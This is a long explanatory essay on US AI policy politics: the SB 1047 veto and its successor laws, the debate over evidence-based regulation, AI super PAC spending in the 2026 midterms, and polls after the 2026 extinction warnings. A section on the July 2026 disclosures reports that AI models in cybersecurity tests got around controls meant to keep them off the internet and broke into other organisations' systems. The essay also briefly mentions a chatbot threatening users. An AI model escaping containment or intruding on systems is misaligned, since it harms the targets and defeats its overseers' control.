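Experts split much as they had over the 2023 extinction statement. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill in a joint letter with Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and the law professor Lawrence Lessig. They called the bill the "bare minimum for effective regulation". Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng opposed it, as did Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose collection of labelled images helped start the modern boom in AI.

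Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed the extinction statement, but his company argued that the federal government should make the rules. Elon Musk and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and got many of them. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the company's subsequent letter to Governor Gavin Newsom as tentative support for the amended bill.

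### Arguments about the bill and about the risk

Much of the public argument was about what the bill said. Some start-up investors warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee how others would misuse their models. An early version made it perjury to lie to the state about safety, but this did not cover mistaken predictions, and Wiener later removed the provision.

Li wrote that the bill's "kill switch" would damage open-source AI, because nobody can shut down copies of a model that other people have downloaded. By then Wiener had limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. Her broader and stronger objection was that a legal duty to prevent catastrophes might persuade companies not to publish their models, because they cannot control what people do with them. Start-ups that spent far less than $100 million would have been exempt, but many of them built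 their products on models that larger companies gave away.

Other opponents attacked the bill's premise. LeCun wrote that summer that fear of existential risk was an illusion spread by a few "delusional think-tanks", and that the vast majority of researchers dismissed it as nonsense or at least premature. The AI Impacts survey does not support his claim about the majority of researchers, since most respondents wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

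Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from California, and several colleagues made a more careful argument in a letter to Newsom, saying there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). That was a fair description of the evidence in 2024, but it did not necessarily justify rejecting the bill, because there are never past examples of an unprecedented disaster that a law is meant to prevent.

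Each side also had polls. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 59% of Californians supported the bill in July and 70% in late August. The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed it, found 28% in favour and 46% against. The Chamber told respondents that small start-ups might be fined tens of millions of dollars if they did not obey "state bureaucrats", and that companies might leave California. The institute described safety tests and liability for companies that had not taken precautions against a catastrophe. Most respondents had probably never heard of the bill, so both sides' polls mainly measured reactions to a description, and the institute's description was closer to the bill's text.

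The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He thought this could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and the bill took no account of whether a company used its model for sensitive or trivial decisions. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted rules "rooted in science and fact".

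Taken literally, Newsom's complaint about size supports a broader law rather than no law. Experts' disagreement about extinction made the veto easier to defend, even though the veto message did not mention that disagreement or call extinction implausible. If every prominent computer scientist had supported the bill, Newsom would have found it harder to argue that science required a different one. After the veto, he asked three experts, including Li, to advise on a replacement.

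### What the later laws kept

Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which followed much of the advice from Li's group. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Alex Bores, a Manhattan Democrat and former software engineer, sponsored it in the state assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to weaken its reporting rules and penalties, which brought it closer to California's law, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026).

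| | SB 1047, before the veto | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No | No |
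| Maximum fine | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, then 30% | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The first fine under SB 1047 could have been $10 million for the smallest model it covered, one that cost $100 million to train. That is ten times the maximum under SB 53. The successors also dropped the rule that could have stopped a company from releasing a model. That rule depended most on settling the experts' dispute, because a court or regulator would have had to decide how dangerous the model was. No one has to make that decision to require a company to publish its safety plan.

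### Should laws wait for evidence?

In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and sixteen colleagues, including Li, published an article calling for AI policy based on science and evidence. They accepted that governments should prepare for AI's risks, but wanted the risks to meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted policies that are hard to reverse.

Casper and two colleagues, including David Krueger, who had proposed the 2023 extinction statement, answered in February 2025 that this standard could prevent the evidence from ever appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant information and choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study what is easy to measure. A good record can mislead them too, as with the space shuttle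 Challenger, which had flown successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986.

Casper and colleagues also argued from history that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had called for more research in order to "deny and delay", and that AI companies could do the same. They printed three passages without naming the speakers and invited readers to guess which one was about AI. One came from a doctor's testimony to Congress about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and one from the letter by Lofgren and her colleagues.

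The passages sound alike, but that is weak evidence about motives or about who is right, because the same sentence about uncertainty could be misleading in one dispute and reasonable in another. The evidence against smoking was already strong by 1965, whereas climate scientists in 1990 were still unsure what had caused the warming so far.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to document tests. They concede that limited knowledge can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 such measures, including registration of powerful models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the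 European Union had fully adopted nine of them by February 2025 and the United States one.

Casper and colleagues are too quick to call the harm from some unnecessary paperwork practically negligible. They also want courts to compare a company's safety documents with those of its competitors, so that a careless company is more likely to lose a lawsuit. That may be a good idea, but it gives companies a serious reason to object to the paperwork.

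In July 2025 Bommasani and a partly different group of colleagues returned to the subject in Science, arguing that policy should be informed by evidence and should also speed up its production. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, require more openness from companies, and protect outside researchers who look for flaws. By this point the two camps wanted many of the same laws. They still disagreed about how much evidence a government should need before it forbids something, a question the successors to SB 1047 had largely avoided.

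### Manufactured doubt, lobbying and honest disagreement

The evidence about catastrophic risk was unsettled, so most of the opposition to SB 1047 was not manufactured doubt. LeCun, Ng and Li were eminent scientists, and LeCun and Ng had been saying much the same thing since before the bill existed. Their views suited companies that opposed regulation, as Baum had predicted, but that does not make the views insincere.

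The Chamber's poll question and the warnings about prison misdescribed a bill rather than a body of evidence, so they are better classed as ordinary lobbying of a fairly dishonest kind.

Martin Casado's essay *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* is closer to the tobacco pattern. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with large investments in AI. He argued in December 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand AI's marginal risks, meaning the risks it adds to those of other computer systems. Like the cigarette makers who asked for more research, he didn't clearly say what evidence would be enough. But independent researchers also thought the evidence was thin, and nobody has produced internal documents like the tobacco companies' showing that Andreessen Horowitz privately believed otherwise.

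The 2024 article on evidence should have disclosed its signatories' financial interests. Casper and colleagues found that five of the seventeen signatories had ties to AI businesses that the article did not mention. One was a vice president at Meta, and Li had co-founded a start-up. A note added in October 2024 said that several signatories had other affiliations, without naming them. These undisclosed ties do not show that the article was an industry project, and Casper and colleagues themselves thank Bommasani for discussing the subject with them.

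People also demand more evidence of harms that are already happening. Casper and colleagues quote the policy adviser Jacob Helberg as saying there had been no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. Researchers had documented biased systems for years, so his claim understated the known evidence more than Lofgren's letter did. This is one person's remark rather than an organised campaign, but it suggests that warnings about present harms would face the same objection even if nobody mentioned extinction.

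### AI money on both sides

After 2024 the fight moved into elections. In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). The network supports light regulation and a single national framework that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave another $25 million, as Sataua (2026) reports in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026) puts the network's total at $140 million by August 2026.

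Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, set up Public First a few months later to support candidates who want stronger safeguards. The group said in June that it had raised $80 million. Jenkins puts Anthropic's contributions at $40 million, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million of his own. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But a group that receives money for public education can spend more of its other donations on candidates. Public First's non-profit arm does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot check how much difference the condition made.

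Unlike the cigarette makers, the AI industry is funding both sides, and even people at the same company disagree. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to Public First's super PAC, which supports regulation, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. OpenAI's president was among the largest donors to the other side. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee that also wants regulation, has support from current and former OpenAI staff and a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz.

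This makes it hard for the industry to appear united in doubting the danger, but it also makes it easier to distrust the people raising the alarm. Anthropic would have to obey the rules it supports, but it might also benefit if they burden its competitors or if customers come to see it as the responsible company. Those who accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger for their own advantage can now cite tens of millions of dollars as evidence.

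The two networks disagree less than you would expect from their advertising budgets. Both accept some safeguards and want to protect children online. CNBC reports that Leading the Future even supports the final version of the RAISE Act. Carson would accept a national law that replaced state laws if it was comprehensive enough.

### The Bores race

In November 2025 Leading the Future announced that it would try to defeat Bores, who was running for Congress. It was copying Fairshake, a cryptocurrency network that had spent $40 million in 2024 against Sherrod Brown, an Ohio senator who lost his seat. The tactic is partly a warning to other politicians, since even a candidate with no strong views on cryptocurrency could see that opposing the industry might lose them an election.

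Piper (2026), in *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC*, argues that this works only when voters are not paying attention, as with cryptocurrency, and that Americans were beginning to care intensely about AI. That probably overstates how high a priority AI was for them. Rogelberg cites a survey in which AI had risen faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. Many people disliked AI, though, so a candidate could present an attack by AI investors as a recommendation.

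Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Groups that favour regulation spent about $19 million supporting him. News reports put Public First's share of that at $12 million to $15 million. Sledge's analysis of official records found that Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million combined, which implies about $13 million from Public First.

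Little of the AI money spent on the 2026 elections went to arguments about AI. The Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, collected more than 175 advertisements from AI-funded committees, and its researchers told Jenkins that most did not discuss AI as a campaign issue. Leading the Future's first advertisement against Bores attacked his support for regulation. Later ones attacked his former job at Palantir, a software company that works for the immigration authorities, even though a Palantir co-founder was among the network's donors.

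Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who took 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause in building data centres, so the result is hard to call a victory for opponents of regulation. Dean Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to back Bores, according to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*. Carson called the result a "tactical defeat" but a strategic victory. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, replied that people only need to spin when they lose.

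Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the pro-regulation group Encode, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks, and that the backlash carried him to within a few thousand votes of winning. The attacks certainly made him famous. But his supporters also spent $19 million, more than twice as much as Leading the Future, so it is impossible to say how much of his rise came from the backlash and how much from their spending. Lasher also had advantages, including $10 million from the former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Both candidates had sponsored the same AI law, so voters may well have chosen between them on other issues.

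The race made Leading the Future less frightening. A person familiar with its strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate on that scale. OpenAI had begun to distance itself from the network and to support stricter rules, including mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models. Carson credits pressure from his side for the shift, but the White House had also become more interested in regulating such models, which gave OpenAI another reason to change its position.

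### The November results

According to Sataua, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats over the whole election cycle. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) uses a different tracker, which puts the total at $72.3 million, with $27.9 million from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups favouring more regulation. The groups favouring more regulation had less money in the bank but had spent more. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million unspent.

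In July Leading the Future could say that 25 of its 28 chosen candidates had won their primaries and only one had lost. Such records mean little, because networks of this kind give small sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, as White (2026) explains in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The general-election candidates whom Gage names, leaving aside most of the safe seats, are a better test:

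| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 won | 0 of 3 won |
| Public First | 4 of 4 won | 1 of 5 won |

A candidate's party predicted the result much better than which network had backed the candidate. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and voters had many reasons for choosing them besides AI. In one Florida district, Public First spent about $857,000 on the Republican, and Leading the Future spent about $260,000 on the Democrat, who won.

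In at least one contest, AI money became a liability. Leading the Future's Republican arm and an allied group that supports data centres spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won by more than four points in a state that Republicans usually win easily. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

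The results may still lead to stronger laws. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes but thinks the Democratic victory makes strong AI legislation much more likely. The new members of Congress include Scott Wiener, who won the San Francisco seat long held by Nancy Pelosi, a prominent opponent of SB 1047.

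## The AI warnings of 2026, the polls and the midterm elections

Super PACs bought election advertisements that mostly left out AI, but the AI companies' own disclosures put it in the news. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. During a cybersecurity test, the models got around the controls that should have kept them off the internet, as Hall (2026) reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three other organisations during tests that someone had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Meta reported a similar case in early August, according to *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (Veiga, 2026).

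In the second week of September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned. He wrote on social media that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "gambling with our lives", and put the chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade at 10%. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher still at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right. Hubinger put his own estimate above 10% and said Anthropic had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

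Both estimates are high even by the standards of worried experts. Assuming rapid progress, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median probability of 10% to a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100. Coxon and Hubinger gave at least that probability to everyone dying by about 2036. But people had an unusual reason to listen to Hubinger, because he was criticising his own employer. When a chemist at RJ Reynolds called the evidence against cigarettes overwhelming in the early 1960s, the public found out only decades later. The chemist was summarising research results, however, and Hubinger was giving a personal forecast.

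On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), also issued a warning in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up, and that within six to twelve months AI might be able to coordinate swarms of agents powerful enough to take over the internet. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated agreement. Nadella had sounded much less worried in 2023.

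### Security failures or early tremors?

The July break-ins come close to Birkland's definition of a focusing event, since they were sudden and showed that greater harm was possible. But they seem to have drawn public attention mainly through specialists. Coxon told Wired that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in had helped persuade him to speak out, although he stressed that the problem was broader. His resignation then reached people whom reports about a failed test probably would not have reached.

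Two organised communities of the kind Birkland described were ready to use the same break-ins to support different requests. Many AI researchers already wanted slower development. In July, 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to build the means to slow it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Security specialists already wanted better defences, and in August more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic, signed a letter from OpenAI calling for collective action on cyberdefence.

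Artem Dinaburg, chief research scientist at the security company Trail of Bits, told Hall that the incidents so far had "generally been security incidents". He declined to make predictions and accepted that alignment looks much harder than his own work. But he thought that if the immediate danger is AI agents getting into systems they should not touch, better security might be easier to achieve and so a better place to start. Some observers also pointed out that people had disabled some of the safeguards in the OpenAI and Anthropic tests.

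Some security experts were less reassuring than others. They had developed their methods against human attackers, who need sleep. Nidhi Aggarwal, of the security company HackerOne, said that 10,000 AI agents working together would eventually find a way in.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as failures of operations more than failures of alignment. In September, after finding a fourth incident, it put more emphasis on the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The two explanations are compatible, because a careless tester can leave a system exposed and a reckless model can then break into it. Neither shows whether future models will break into systems when nobody has made a mistake, and the October review of the evidence on loss of control still rated that evidence as weak. Depending on whether they already expected catastrophe, people could treat the break-ins as an early sign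 of it or as a reason to fix the test equipment.

### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction two days before Amodei's essay. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) reports that on 13 September he told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". He said some safeguards were possible, but that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he called the warnings "a hoax" in a telephone call with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, who also considers the risks overblown. *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Trump wrote that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT".

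Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont is a partial example, since it came to support phasing out CFCs, although it expected to sell the substitutes. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, suspected that Amodei had a similar motive and wanted rules that would hold back newer competitors. Trump and Sacks were defending the same policy with conflicting arguments, since the same rules could hardly both bankrupt the leading companies and protect them from competition.

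Sacks also argued that companies frightened of their own models can slow down without anyone's permission. That is true of each company separately, but Amodei replied that one company acting alone would not be enough, presumably because its competitors would carry on. Companies that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, so he asked the government for an exemption. He also promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

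The argument about China is harder to dismiss, because an American slowdown would achieve much less if Chinese companies caught up and kept going. President Xi Jinping said in July that AI must not evade human control, but that was not a promise to slow down. Amodei's plan included negotiations with China, and Coxon hoped that Chinese researchers looking at the same problems would reach the same conclusion.

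Congressional leaders were more receptive than the president. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, wanted "some guardrails" and proposed one big meeting with industry leaders, but said nobody needed to panic. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, called for decisive action and complained that Republicans were letting members go home for the rest of September. Superville and Tang note that neither man said what Congress should do.

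### What Americans told pollsters in September

Pollsters responded faster than Congress. Politico hired Public First, a London polling company that shares its name with the campaign network supporting AI regulation, to question 2,064 American adults online from 13 to 15 September. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could eventually destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. About one American in six is therefore far more pessimistic than the typical AI expert, at least when polled during a week of alarming news.

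On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". It also found that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies, even if the standards slowed development, and 9% opposed them.

The 73% figure is not comparable with the much lower figure from an April 2023 poll. In that poll, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI might wipe out the human race, and 46% said very or somewhat concerned. The 73% figure comes from a question about what "could potentially threaten" human survival, and many things could do that without ending it. The word "concerned" is also ambiguous in both questions, because some people will say they are concerned about an outcome they think very unlikely, just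 because it would be terrible.

The same Quinnipiac poll better shows how much opinion had changed. In September, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, compared with 55% in March. The share expecting more good than harm was 34% both times. These results suggest that the warnings did not turn the public against AI in general, and that much of the public was already hostile before the summer. They don't prove that the warnings failed, because a warning about extinction gives people little reason to change their minds about AI in their daily lives.

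*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys from 2026 to see how much the wording mattered. It used only surveys that chose people at random, because panels that anyone can join sometimes produce absurd results. In one such panel, a fifth of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question, the figure was 3%.

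The wording of the AI questions greatly affected the answers. Pew asked 3,488 adults in June whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Thirty-seven per cent said equally both, and only 9% were more excited. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do harm or good, with no middle option, and about a third of respondents gave the positive answer. Negative answers still outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys.

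In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, the same share as in August 2023. Concern had risen around the time that ChatGPT spread, and it lasted while experts went on disagreeing about the danger.

Responses to questions about what to do depended even more on the options offered. Politico's poll offered two main options, and 48% chose to pause development while 31% chose to continue it. Quinnipiac's offered four, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who choose a pause when the alternative is to continue as before may prefer something in between.

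The polls also suggest that Americans had taken in only part of Coxon and Hubinger's worries. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. But when Quinnipiac asked people to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

Quinnipiac found that 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet in Politico's poll, about half thought that AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, and only 26% dismissed the warnings as marketing. Critics of the 2023 extinction statement had feared that executives' signatures would make it look like an advertisement. Most people do not seem to have taken the warnings that way in 2026, possibly because a researcher had just quit his job over the issue.

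### A worry that few voters put first

These polls measured how concerned people were about AI, not how it ranked against other issues. AI did much worse when voters had to name a single issue. In July, before the resignations, Pew asked 2,779 registered voters which one issue they most wanted candidates for Congress to talk about. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29% named an economic issue, including 15% who named the cost of living. Government ethics came next at 9%, followed by immigration at 7% and healthcare at 5%. AI fell below the 4% needed to appear in the published list.

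The September warnings seem to have had little effect on this. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), published on 29 October, found that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran led voters' priorities. Because the two polls used different questions, they cannot rule out that AI rose somewhat as a priority between them, but it was not among the leading issues in either.

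Congressional staff had expected AI to matter little to voters. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Of those staff, 93% named inflation and 6% named AI or data centres. An official who shared this view had little electoral reason to spend time on AI, even if many constituents told pollsters they were worried about it.

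The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Nearly as many said the same about protecting American workers. But respondents could call every goal important, so the result shows what they want from AI policy without showing how it ranks against concerns like the price of food.

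Voters who cared about AI were often worried about dangers other than existential risk. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving lorries, and then brought up the film *The Terminator*. Much of the election argument was about data centres, which people in both parties blamed for taking farmland and water and raising electricity bills. This fits the earlier message tests, in which jobs did best and extinction worst. It also means that AI could become more important politically without existential risk becoming more important.

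In a discussion The Argument published before the summer's disclosures, Kobe Yank-Jacobs asked what would make AI matter more to voters, and worried that the answer was "a crisis". Another participant compared the issue with abortion. Polls had shown that most Americans opposed ending the constitutional right to abortion, but they did not show how much ending it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022. The AI break-ins were alarming, but they did not affect most voters as directly as that ruling did.

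### A new gap between liberals and conservatives

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, liberals and conservatives were about equally worried that AI would end humanity, at 42% and 45%. By September 2026, the share had risen to 61% among liberals but had hardly changed among conservatives, at 44%.

Other surveys from 2026 found Democrats more worried than Republicans, by differing amounts.

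| Survey | Answer | Left | Right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% | −3 |
| YouGov, early 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end humanity | Democrats 46% | Republicans 37% | 9 |
| Pew, June 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | Democrats 56% | Republicans 49% | 7 |
| Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | Harris voters 70% | Trump voters 60% | 10 |
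| YouGov, September 2026 | Concerned that AI will end humanity | Liberals 61% | Conservatives 44% | 17 |
| Economist/YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | Democrats 53% | Republicans 29% | 24 |
| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | Democrats 76% | Republicans 54% | 22 |

The last two figures come from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Only YouGov's question about AI ending humanity appears in the table twice, so the table does not establish that the gap tripled over the summer. YouGov recruits people who volunteer for its panel, a method Roser avoided, so its exact percentages deserve some caution. Still, the 19-point change among liberals on the question about AI ending humanity is too large to ignore.

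The gap seems to be fairly recent. In an October 2025 survey, which Travis M. wrote up in more detail, Clearer Thinking asked Americans about 16 worries about AI. Politics had no statistically significant effect on overall concern, although conservatives were slightly less worried about inequality and discrimination. An average over 16 worries could hide a difference on extinction, so the survey doesn't rule out an earlier gap on that question.

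Trump's remarks in September cannot have caused the whole party gap, since Pew had already found a small one in June. But he had been promoting rapid AI development since returning to office in January 2025, and liberals may have reacted against that, as some Republicans reacted against Al Gore on climate change. Democrats also care more than Republicans about AI's environmental harm, according to AP-NORC, and people who dislike data centres may become more willing to believe other bad things about the technology. None of these surveys can separate the two explanations.

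Republicans and Democrats are still much less divided over AI than over climate change. In the AP-NORC poll, a majority of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, and similar shares of both parties wanted the government to keep it under human control. Neither party has a clear lead with voters on the issue. In Pew's July survey, 51% agreed with neither party on AI, by far the highest figure for any of the survey's 12 policy areas. In September, 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

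Party leaders could change that quickly. Trump has told his supporters that the danger is a hoax, while the Republican speaker of the House has told them that AI needs guardrails. Barack Obama advised Democrats in September to campaign on a plan for AI safety, protection for children and help for people who lose their jobs. Following his advice may help Democratic candidates and help get a law passed, but it could also lead Republican voters to see worrying about AI as something Democrats do.

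### Whether attention lasted

Before the September warnings, the Trump administration had relied on voluntary and improvised measures. An executive order in June let companies decide whether to submit new models for government review. The same month, officials banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks because they feared people could get around the models' safeguards. Garekar explains that they had to use export controls because no law dealt specifically with AI safety.

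The September debate produced no such law before the election, but it led to more detailed proposals. In late November, Amodei (2026) published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five. Three would require companies to assess risks, accept testing and audits, and give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. The other two are a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems with little human help, and a broader effort to control the pace of progress.

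California's SB 1047 included regular outside audits, but the laws that followed it left them out. The speed limit goes further than the bill or those laws, because somebody would have to decide how fast is too fast. Legislators in California and New York had avoided judgments of that kind, and experts who disagree about the danger will probably disagree about the limit too. Amodei's principles at least address one criticism of the 2023 extinction statement, that it gave officials nothing to adopt.

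Researchers and executives were still arguing about the pace of AI in December, but the public's interest is harder to judge. In an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, conducted from 9 to 13 October, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". Opinion was still negative a month after Coxon resigned, as it had been in March. But people can dislike AI without thinking about it much, and Gallup's list of priorities suggests that most voters were more concerned about other issues by the end of October. Any federal law based on Amodei's principles will probably have to wait for the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.
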